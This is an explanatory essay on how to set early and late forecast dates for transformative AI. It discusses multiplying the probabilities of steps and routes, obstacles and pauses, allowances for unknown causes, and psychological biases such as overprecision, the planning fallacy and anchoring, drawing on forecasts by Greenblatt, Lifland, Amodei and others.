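AI only partly met these milestones. By April 2026, Greenblatt had found that AI could often do months of work on large software projects whose results were easy and cheap to check. Its time horizon on such tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's tests, but Greenblatt had expected only 4 times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, its time horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. AI also showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, and its judgement was improving more slowly.

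Greenblatt therefore raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but the April post gave no new figure for powerful AI by early 2027. The increase partly reversed Greenblatt's August 2025 update in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which had roughly halved the estimated chance of fully automated AI research within three years.

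The 6% should therefore be read as a forecast from November 2025, and later evidence points to faster progress. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. In October 2026, NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thought AI was more likely to become able to improve itself without human help in 2027 than in 2028. Greenblatt's method remains more useful than his number because readers can still compare the milestones with what happened.

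### Many steps and several routes

People who doubt an early date often argue that too many things would have to go right. If arrival by 2029 requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening in time, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. People who take the date seriously may reply that transformative AI could arrive by more than one route. If there are three routes and each has a 17% chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.83³, or about 57%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%.

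Both calculations assume that the outcomes are unrelated. But steps towards advanced AI share causes, such as the supply of computing power and how well current training methods work. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to build, and each step has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of completing all five is 77% if AI is easy and 2% if it is hard, which averages to 40%.

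The same shared cause makes extra routes less valuable. If AI is easy, one of the three routes will almost certainly succeed, and if it is hard, all three will probably fail:

| | One route of five steps | At least one of three routes |
|---|---|---|
| All steps and routes unrelated | 17% | 42% |
| Same 70% per step, but AI is either easy or hard | 40% | 52% |

If the three routes were independent and each had a 40% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 78%, so the dependence between them lowers the chance by 26 percentage points. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, having three would be no better than having one. When every step on a list is required, the same kind of dependence instead raises the chance of success.

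A long list of steps can make an early date look impossible even when every probability seems generous. Someone could split each of the five steps in two and give each half an 80% chance, which sounds more optimistic than 70%. The product would fall from 17% to 11%, although nothing about AI has changed. Each half would need a chance of about 84% to keep the product the same. With twenty steps at 80%, the product is just over 1%. The forecast that put transformative AGI by 2043 below 1% was a product of this kind, so its result depends heavily on how its authors divided up the problem.

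To reduce the error, the forecaster should ask, as with a cost limit, how likely each step is *if all the earlier ones have already happened in time*. They should also ask whether AI could get around a step. For instance, robots that can do every physical job are essential if the threshold is AI that can do every occupation, but may not be if the threshold is a doubling of the rate of technological progress.

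The opposite mistake is to reject an early date because each route to it is unlikely. Greenblatt's essay describes several ways progress could beat the trend, including AI speeding up its own research, better reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a major new algorithm. If four unrelated routes each have a 3% chance of working by a given year, there is an 11% chance that at least one does, which is enough to make that year the 10% date.

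Greenblatt allowed for a break from the trend, writing that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough. Greenblatt estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend had happened about once every ten years. At a 10% chance per year, the chance of one in the 16 months from November 2025 to March 2027 is about 13%. If slightly under half of such breakthroughs were big enough and came early enough to produce powerful AI by then, they alone would account for the whole 6%.

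## Setting the 90% date

A trend shows when an event is due if nothing interferes, but the 90% date depends mostly on what might interfere. In the simple coding model, even the slow case, with a tiny present speedup and slow growth, reached the Automated Coder in July 2032. Lifland's 90% date for the same milestone, also from August 2026, was October 2070. For the model to produce a date that late, the gain from AI would have to double only once every five years, which no current evidence suggests. The later date therefore has to come mainly from possibilities outside the model, such as something stopping the trend or the trend never having been a good guide.

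The forecaster therefore has to imagine that AI still hasn't arrived decades from now, and ask why:

1. List the obstacles that could hold it back for years.
2. Estimate how likely each is to be the main cause of delay, and how long it would last.
3. Set aside some probability for causes that aren't on the list, including the chance that the whole picture is wrong.
4. Add up the chance that AI still hasn't arrived by several distant years, and find the year when the total falls to 10%. If it is still above 10% in 2100, there is no 90% date this century.

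### Obstacles and how long they last

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI as capable as a whole nation of brilliant people. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions that might delay it for ten years, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He assigned the other half to the chance that AI's skill at tasks with checkable results would not carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he was almost sure it would.

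Other forecasters also worry about messy work. Wiblin describes the best attempts to measure how well AI handles it, which are still rather odd. They include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds that AI may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from, or may need a better form of memory than the notes it now keeps.

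Some of these obstacles might not last long. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guessed that the problem of getting AI to keep learning on the job might be mostly solved by 2029 or 2030, while some Anthropic employees expected this in 2026. A three-year obstacle can substantially shift a median of 2030, but it can't explain a 90% date of 2060. A date that late requires obstacles that could last for decades, or several shorter ones in a row.

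### Slowdowns and pauses

Companies and governments may also deliberately slow AI down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

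The delay would probably have a tiny effect on arrival dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or slightly more if the model behind the estimate is missing something. Most progress would continue during the delay because research would continue.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule applies throughout the coming acceleration:

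| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives similar estimates for superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both this estimate and the earlier one rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

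None of these measures matters to a 90% date decades away. A slowdown by the United States alone might do more, but China would continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. So a US slowdown would slow China too, but it seems more likely to delay arrival by a year or two than by decades. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

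A long agreed pause is a different kind of obstacle. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Alexander thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to one before humans could no longer stop AI, a threshold close to Ord's. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

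Forecasters can see how this argument affects their dates without settling it. Suppose that, without a pause, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which puts the 90% date 22 years away, and that a pause would delay arrival by exactly 30 years. A 5% chance of such a pause moves the 90% date to 28 years away, a 10% chance moves it to 33, a 20% chance to 38 and a 40% chance to 44. The first ten percentage points account for half of the 22-year increase. Someone who thinks a pause is unlikely, but not very unlikely, should therefore have a much later 90% date than someone who ignores the possibility.

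A 40% chance of a pause also moves the median from 7 years away to 17. This calculation assumes a pause is equally likely whether AI comes early or late. Alexander expects pauses to be more likely when progress is slow, because there is more time for warnings and negotiation. If so, the early dates would change less.

### Causes nobody has listed

Alexander's 25%, 50% and 75% dates for AGI were 2027, 2034 and 2045, assuming no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Alexander can name reasons why AGI might arrive somewhat later than the median, such as a shortage of computing power. For dates after 2045, the main reason is "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". Alexander also wants to leave room for the views of intelligent people who expect AI to develop slowly, and admits to a rather naive feeling that nothing dramatic ever happens.

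He doesn't give a 90% date, but it would depend on the yearly chance of AGI after 2045. His dates imply a yearly chance of about 6% between 2027 and 2045. If that continued, the 90% date would be about 2060. But someone who reached 2045 without AGI and concluded that they had been fundamentally wrong would be unlikely to keep expecting a 6% chance each year. If the yearly chance fell to 2%, the 90% date would be about 2090.

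Halstead made this kind of allowance by cutting the model's chances of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by 2035. We get the same figures if we give the model an 80% chance of being right and assume that, if it is wrong, the Automated Coder has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Halstead didn't describe the cuts that way, and other splits would fit equally well, but working out such a split is a useful way to check an adjustment made by instinct. A forecaster who thinks the model is less than 20% likely to be wrong can see that the cut was too large.

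Some of Halstead's doubts were specific. For example, AI's alignment and its judgement about what is true might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the trend. The AI Futures Project had also not updated some of the model's input data since December, and Halstead had since come to expect more investment, which would bring arrival forward.

Lifland moved the forecast later to allow for "unknown model limitations and mistakes", as with the project's older model. That model's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030. In August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate, but adjusted the new model's forecast by less because the team had tested that model better.

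By November the adjustment looked less successful. TheZvi reports that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. If AI can replace researchers in 2027, it can replace coders by then too, so the old model's December 2028 was closer to this new estimate than Lifland's adjusted date of 2030. This is a good reason to be careful about moving a median for unknown problems, but a weaker reason to shorten the 90% date, since fast progress in 2026 doesn't rule out a war or a ban in 2028.

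Kokotajlo made no such allowance in August, because he knew of no other consideration strong enough to move his forecast far from the model's. This helps explain why his 90% date and Lifland's are forty years apart.

### How much to set aside

It is tempting to object that this makes the 90% date arbitrary, because a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing how much probability to set aside. The objection is partly right. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if the forecaster's picture is correct, and a 1% chance if it isn't:

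| Chance that the picture is wrong | 10% date (years away) | 90% date (years away) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 22 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 26 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 33 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 47 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 70 |

A forecaster who assigns a 20% chance, rather than 10%, to their list being incomplete or their understanding of AI being wrong more than doubles the time until their 90% date. Assigning 0% is also a choice, but it is hard to defend because it rules out both possibilities. Forecasters who can't decide between 10% and 20% should say so and give the 90% date as a range.

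Forecasters can also look at how wrong similar models have been. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The old model's date, December 2028, was three years away, so the revision multiplied the wait by 2 to 2.7. Applying the same factors to Halstead's model, which reached nearly 90% in January 2035, gives a 90% date between 2043 and 2049. Halstead chose January 2050, so the adjustment was about as large, in proportion, as the upper end of the AI Futures Project's revision. That seems reasonable for a date that should have only a one in ten chance of being too early.

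This is a rough guide, because a revision is only a change of opinion, and nobody will know how large the real errors were until the event happens. The record is also short, and all of it comes from the same few people.

Several later surprises went the other way, with AI progressing faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the coming year's progress in software engineering. Only a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. In November, METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues, whose fastest model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup.

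A surprise like that should make forecasters trust the model less. Suppose they had given a 10% chance that the model was wrong in a way that made the speedup 30% likely. After seeing the speedup, they should raise that chance to at least 45%, since (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.45. This wider uncertainty spreads out the forecast, but because the model predicted progress that was too slow, the speedup also shifts the forecast earlier. Both effects make the 10% date earlier. The wider spread makes the 90% date later, but the shift towards earlier dates may well be larger.

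Unknown causes can also bring arrival forward, but they don't cancel out the unknown delays. If we start from the case above with 10% set aside for unknown delays, and set aside another 10% for unknown help that would give AI a 50% chance of arriving each year, the 10% date moves from 1.1 years away to 0.7. The 90% date only moves from 33 years away to 32, because most of the probability we shift to faster arrival was already on dates long before then.

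Halstead allowed for both kinds when estimating the time between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, so Halstead capped this stage at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, giving each of the four options an equal chance. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that the stage must last at least six months, in case real research has unavoidable steps that the model lacks.

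### Amodei, Erdil and AI as a normal technology

According to Forethought, Amodei wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". A year later he told Patel there was a 90% chance of it arriving by early 2036. If "almost certainly" meant at least 90%, Amodei's 90% date became about five years later. His best guess stayed very early, with roughly even odds of arrival within one to three years.

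In the same interview, Amodei said that 2030 was about the latest plausible date for AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars a year, and he expected the "country of geniuses" to come before that. This is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance that no such AI exists in 2036. The answers may differ because he thought of Taiwan when asked about ten years, but not when describing how revenue would grow. His ten-year estimate is probably the better guide to his 90% date, because it came with a list of obstacles.

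In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still expected AI of this kind soon if the trends linking computing power to ability held for another year or two. Nobody can test the 2030 claim yet. Redwood Research reported that Greenblatt expected Anthropic's separate prediction of early 2027 to prove clearly false by the middle of that year, but missing that date would be weak evidence about the 2030 claim.

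Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Erdil's dates have moved earlier since 2023 but remain among the latest from well-known forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts fifteen forecasts up to April 2026, lists Erdil's last, apparently in order of date. Alexander considers Epoch AI's researchers the smartest people with late timelines, but doesn't understand why they don't expect AI to speed up its own development. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against them on that point, though research at one company is much narrower than all remote work.

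A forecaster can give Erdil's view some weight even while disagreeing with it. If we put 20% weight on a constant hazard with a median of 2045, and 80% on a 10% chance of arrival each year, the 90% date moves from 22 years away to 30.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and argue that its effects on society will spread over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Their claim is mainly about how AI is used, so the arrival of very capable AI in 2028 would not refute it. Amodei accepts part of the argument. Large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months later than individual developers do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. Polio still exists decades after the vaccine was developed.

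The evidence so far suggests that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Anthropic's yearly revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, to between $9 billion and $10 billion, and Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer makers at the same stage. AI may also help companies adopt it. Alexander attributes almost all the chance of a delay longer than ten years to regulation, and points out that regulation has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving car company, by only about five years. But rising revenue doesn't show that most jobs have changed. If a forecaster's threshold is a change in the world, slow adoption belongs on the list of obstacles, with a substantial chance of lasting twenty years.

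### Adding up the late tail

The table below combines the steps for an imaginary forecaster. Each row is a different possible main cause of delay, so no future is counted twice. The last three columns give the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by each column's year if that row's cause is the main one.

| Main cause of delay | Chance | Not by 2040 | Not by 2060 | Not by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
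| Nothing serious | 50% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Current methods fail at messy work | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| War, or a shortage of chips or money | 10% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Ban or agreed pause | 10% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| A cause not on the list | 10% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **All causes together** | **100%** | **30%** | **12.5%** | **4%** |

To get each total, the forecaster multiplies each chance by the figure for that year and adds up the column. The 90% date is about 2072, when the total falls to 10%, assuming it declines steadily between 2060 and 2100. If the forecaster had moved the 10% for unlisted causes to "nothing serious", the date would have been about 2058.

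The last column shows whether a 90% date exists. Here it does, because only 4% of the probability remains in 2100. But a long pause could end in a catastrophe that prevents AI from ever arriving. Alexander, who calls these numbers invented, gives a 15% chance that humanity would destroy itself during a 30-year pause, with 5% each from bioweapons, nuclear war and social decline. If the chance of a pause is 40%, that puts 6% on "never". Adding the 4% already in the column makes 10%, so the forecaster should write "none before 2100".

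## Checking both dates for known errors of judgement

To set both dates, a forecaster has to guess how fast a trend will grow, how long a ban might last and how much probability to leave for causes nobody has listed. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in guesses like these. Most of their experiments used general-knowledge questions or students' coursework, so the results suggest which way an AI date is likely to be wrong, but rarely by how much.

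### Ranges that are too narrow

Overprecision means giving a range that is too narrow for the confidence claimed. The best-known demonstration is Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, written in 1969 and republished online in 2013. They asked Harvard students to estimate a list of quantities. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) explains that for each quantity, the students gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. Half of the true values should therefore have fallen inside the ranges, but only a third did, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

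People who claim near certainty are also wrong too often. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes students who estimated how long a programming assignment would take them. They gave a minimum they were 99% sure to exceed and a maximum they were 99% sure not to exceed. Only 2% of the students should have finished outside their range, but 43% did. Experts also make this mistake. When physicists measure a constant such as the speed of light more precisely, the new value often lies outside the old error bars.

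Part of the trouble may be that 90% confidence doesn't feel very different from 60%. People who give a set of 90% ranges and then estimate how many are right tend to say about six in ten.

Overprecision puts both dates too close to the median, so the 10% date is too late and the 90% date is too early. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast may be an example, because after METR's November report it seemed to have given too little probability to early dates, but one surprise isn't enough to show this.

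Suppose a forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 3, 12 and 48 years away. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study of experts whose 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, much better than in earlier studies. If the forecaster is as good as those experts and misses equally often on each side, the 10% date is really a 16% date and the 90% date an 84% date. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 10% and 90% dates should differ from the 50% date by a factor of about 6, not 4. That moves the 10% date from 3 years away to 2, and the 90% date from 48 years away to 71.

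Nobody has measured overprecision in AI dates, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show that the same error can shift the 10% date by one year and the 90% date by more than twenty.

The experts in that study first named a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, without aiming for any particular confidence. They then said how confident they were that the range contained the answer. Doing the same with years is also a good check on a forecaster's two dates. If their confidence is below 80%, they can widen the range.

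Another check is to work out the two dates separately. The forecaster writes down reasons for early arrival and then the 10% date, and on another day writes down reasons for late arrival and then the 90% date. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave a lower and an upper limit separately, each with 90% confidence. The two tasks are equivalent, since a tenth of the probability should lie beyond each limit. Soll and Klayman suggested that working out each limit separately brings more evidence to mind. The improvement was modest, so this check won't remove overconfidence, but it takes only a few minutes.

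### Projects that finish late

People often expect their own project to go as planned even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and colleagues asked students to name the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. The essay *Planning Fallacy* gives the results:

| Students' confidence of finishing by the date | Share who finished by then |
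|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 99% | 45% |

All three dates were too early, and even the one that students thought almost certain had less than an even chance.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their theses. Their best estimates averaged 34 days, but they took 55 or 56 days on average. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delays were longer. The students had also said when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by the date they gave.

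If this carried over to AI, both dates would be too early and the 90% date would need the larger correction. But most AI forecasters aren't building the technology they forecast, and the same researchers found that observers make the opposite mistake and predict dates that are too late. They asked 123 people to predict when other students would finish a computer assignment. Each observer saw one student's prediction, along with that student's plans, past record or both. On average, the students expected to take 5.5 days, the observers expected them to take 8.5, and they actually took 6.8. Observers thought more about what might go wrong, but their predictions were no more accurate.

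A thesis also has only one author, whereas any of several companies could build transformative AI, so a delay at one of them matters less.

The planning fallacy seems most relevant to forecasts by AI companies' own staff, such as Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Companies may also have a reason to give early dates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a report on 31 large road projects in Norway. On average, the roads cost what planners had budgeted when construction began, but 53% more than the estimates parliament saw when deciding whether to build them. A date an AI company gives investors may be more like the estimates for parliament, though nobody has shown this.

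An outside forecaster would do better to ask who made each prediction they are relying on, and to check how long that person's or company's earlier projects took compared with their plans. There is no good case for moving both dates later just because students hand in their work late.

Remembering past delays may not be enough to correct optimism. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students recall how they had done on similar assignments, and the students were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also described how past problems could make them finish the current assignment at their usual time. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate on average, because they were now too late as often as too early.

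### Windows of different lengths

The chance that something happens within six months can't be lower than the chance that it happens within three, and it should be a good deal higher unless nearly all the risk falls in the first three months. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a large forecasting tournament, tested whether forecasters allow for this. They asked one randomly chosen group for the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and another for the chance that it would fall within six.

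Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance that the regime would fall within three months and 41% within six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk was steady, a 15% chance in three months implies 1 − 0.85², or 28%, in six, so the superforecasters were nearly consistent. A 40% chance in three months implies 64% in six, far above the 41% that ordinary forecasters gave. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had expected most people to ignore the period and answer an easier question, perhaps how shaky the regime seemed, so that they would give much the same number for any period.

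People also overestimate how much of their own work they can do in a short period. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software professionals how much of a project they could complete in a given time. Those given 20 hours expected to finish about 20% of it, while those given 100 hours expected to finish 50%. Those given the shorter period therefore expected to work twice as fast.

For AI, neglecting the length of the window makes short-term chances too high and long-term chances too low. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a steady 5% chance of arrival each year, but their answers hardly change with the number of years:

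| Within | Steady 5% a year | Answers that neglect the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23% | 35% |
| 10 years | 40% | 40% |
| 20 years | 64% | 47% |
| 40 years | 87% | 55% |

These answers put the 10% date just over one year away, when it should be about two. The 90% date should be 45 years away, but the answers imply a yearly chance of arrival of only 0.8% between years 20 and 40. If that rate continued, the 90% date would be more than 200 years away.

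Someone who saw only the last column might think the forecaster expected the hazard rate to fall, which can be reasonable if growth in computing power is about to slow. To check whether they really expect this, the forecaster should work out the yearly chance for each stretch of years and write down a reason for every large drop. If they can't think of one, they should raise the later chances or lower the earlier ones.

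Answering for several periods at once probably also helps. The AI researchers who gave probabilities in the 2023 survey answered for three periods, and their median answers show little sign of this error. Each group that Tetlock and colleagues questioned saw only one period, so its members had nothing to compare it with.

### Stories and lists of obstacles

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description, and that a more detailed description of the same event tends to seem more likely. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that description A brings to mind, and B is the alternative, then

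judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Unpacking" A, or naming the different ways it could happen, tends to increase s(A). In one experiment, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Unpacking made the estimate more accurate in this case, since more than nine in ten deaths were natural. But unpacking only one side can push the estimate too far towards that side.

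Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2032. To them, the evidence for arrival has a strength of 3 and the evidence against it 7, so they say 30%. If they then think through several routes to early arrival, the strength of the evidence for it might rise to 5, raising their answer to 5/12, or 42%. If they instead list wars, chip shortages and bans, the evidence against might rise to 12, lowering their answer to 3/15, or 20%. If they do both, they get 5/17, or 29%, close to their original 30%.

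A detailed story about success can also make people too optimistic. *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment by Buehler and colleagues in which people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A scenario that follows AI month by month to an early arrival might affect readers in the same way, although nobody seems to have tested this.

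Breaking work into parts can lead people to predict a longer total time if they have to estimate each part. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that this has happened with software work. A plausible reason is that listing the tasks reminds people of work they would have forgotten. A forecaster who imagines a story of AI development may therefore reach an earlier date than one who lists the work left to do, even if both know the same facts.

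Listing routes to success to set the 10% date and obstacles to set the 90% date tends to make the early date earlier and the late date later. That may help if the range was too narrow, but the lists won't necessarily widen it by the right amount.

The check is to take a single year, such as 2035, and spend equal time listing ways transformative AI could have arrived by then and reasons it might not have. If the forecaster's probability changes a lot when they look at only one of the lists, it depends heavily on what they happened to think about.

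### Publicised years and shared opinions

Anchoring is the pull of a number that people have just seen, even if they know it is irrelevant. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen told groups of software professionals that a customer expected a task to take a certain number of hours, and instructed them to ignore this when making their own estimate:

| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
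| none given | 160 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

Four hours was an absurd expectation, yet it affected the estimates more than an expectation of 40 hours did. In another study, professionals who had seen a customer's expectation said it had affected them only a little or not at all. The effect persisted, though somewhat weaker, when the researchers paid real software companies for estimates.

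A much-publicised year such as 2027 could pull all three dates in an AI forecast towards itself in the same way, though the experiments didn't test this. A forecaster's 10% date is often close to such a year already, so the 90% date has much further to move. Anchors also tend to have large effects when people are very uncertain, which again makes the 90% date more vulnerable.

The forecaster's own median can be an anchor too. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that professionals estimated 195 hours for a medium-sized task just after estimating a large one, but 95 hours just after estimating a small one. Someone who writes down the median first may therefore put the other dates too close to it. It seems safer to start with the 10% and 90% dates, although this order hasn't been tested directly for AI.

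The only sure protection against an anchor is never to see it, which is hardly possible for anyone who follows AI. A forecaster can at least approach the 90% date from both sides, first moving later from a year that is clearly too early, such as 2028, until the date seems reasonable, and then moving earlier from 2200. People tend to stop at the first reasonable value they reach, so the two answers will probably differ. If they are 2055 and 2090, any date in between seems reasonable to the forecaster, and a single publicised year could easily decide which one they choose.

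Other forecasters' opinions are better evidence than an arbitrary number and deserve some weight. But people who have all read the same models and talked to each other make a mistake if they treat their agreement as independent confirmation. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, their average is only as reliable as the average of about 1.6 independent forecasters. Someone who counts them as ten independent forecasters will be too confident in the group's median, and will set the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early. If the whole group is wrong in the same direction, both dates will also be shifted in that direction.

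Group discussion can widen a range or make it more optimistic, perhaps depending on who speaks up. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software professionals for 90% ranges for how long a project would take. Individuals' ranges contained the actual time in 10% of cases, and ranges agreed in teams contained it in 40%. The more cautious members seemed to have the most influence on their teams. But *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that when Buehler and colleagues followed hundreds of business students through group projects, the groups' estimates were even more optimistic than the members' own. Neither study measured what happens when forecasters simply defer to each other.

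The forecasts people hear about may also be unusual. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen imagine ten painters bidding for a job, each as likely to overestimate the time needed as to underestimate it. A customer who always accepts the lowest bid will usually choose someone who underestimated, and may come to believe that all painters are too optimistic. It is plausible, but not established, that journalists and readers likewise pass on the most striking AI dates, in which case the dates people hear could be earlier than what forecasters as a whole believe.

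A forecaster can guard against this by keeping two sets of dates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also considers other people's views. They should publish both or say which they are giving. Otherwise, other forecasters may defer to dates that already reflect their own opinion. It also helps to trace each outside forecast back to its model or data, and to count forecasts that share a source as one.

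### Outcomes that sound absurd

Some people dismiss transformative AI within three years because it sounds like science fiction. In the 2023 survey, some of the researchers who gave HLMI no chance of arriving within ten years may have been reacting this way. Others may have had good technical reasons, so that answer alone doesn't prove a mistake.

The same reaction can affect the late tail. A world without superintelligence in 2080 may sound just as ridiculous to someone who spends all day with people who expect it by 2030. Dismissing that possibility makes the 90% date too early, just as dismissing early arrival makes the 10% date too late.

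Of these errors, confusing strange outcomes with unlikely ones has the least evidence behind it. People plausibly do this, but none of the experiments described here tested it for technology dates. Strangeness can also be a good reason for doubt, since most predictions that civilisation is about to change completely have been wrong. A forecaster therefore shouldn't raise a probability just because the outcome sounds absurd.

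A forecaster can check a very low probability by looking for a reason for it that doesn't mention how the outcome sounds. If they give 1% to arrival by 2029, they should be able to name the step that will take too long. They can also ask whether they would sell, for $2, a ticket that pays $100 if AI arrives by then. If they give 1% to arrival after 2080, they should be able to say why none of the obstacles on their list could last that long.

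### Which way each date is likely to be wrong

| Error | 10% date | 90% date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprecision | too late | too early | Set each end separately, then judge how likely the range is to contain the truth |
| Planning fallacy (builders' forecasts) | too early | too early, probably by more | Compare the builder's past plans with what happened |
| Observers' pessimism (outsiders' forecasts) | too late | too late | Ask whether the same delay could hold back every builder |
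| Neglect of the window's length | too early | too late | Work out the yearly chance for each stretch and explain any drop |
| Unpacking only early routes | too early | too early | Spend as long on obstacles as on routes |
| Unpacking only obstacles | too late | too late | Spend as long on routes as on obstacles |
| Anchoring on an early publicised year | usually too early | too early | Approach the date from both sides |
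| Deference to a shared circle | too late if the circle's median is sound | too early if the circle's median is sound | Keep a separate forecast of one's own, and count shared sources once |
| Dismissing what sounds absurd | too late | too early | Name the obstacle, or say why none could last |

Experiments support the general effect in most of these rows, but not its application to AI. The exceptions are deference, which has only indirect support from evidence on groups, and the dismissal of absurd outcomes, which is only plausible.

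These errors move the dates in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. For the forecaster with a 90% date 48 years away, the rough correction for overprecision moved the date to 71 years away. Neglect of the window would cancel this correction only if it had already made the date about 23 years too late, which would be a coincidence. Also, not every forecaster makes every error. A company researcher with a detailed scenario of success and an engineer with a long list of obstacles need opposite corrections.

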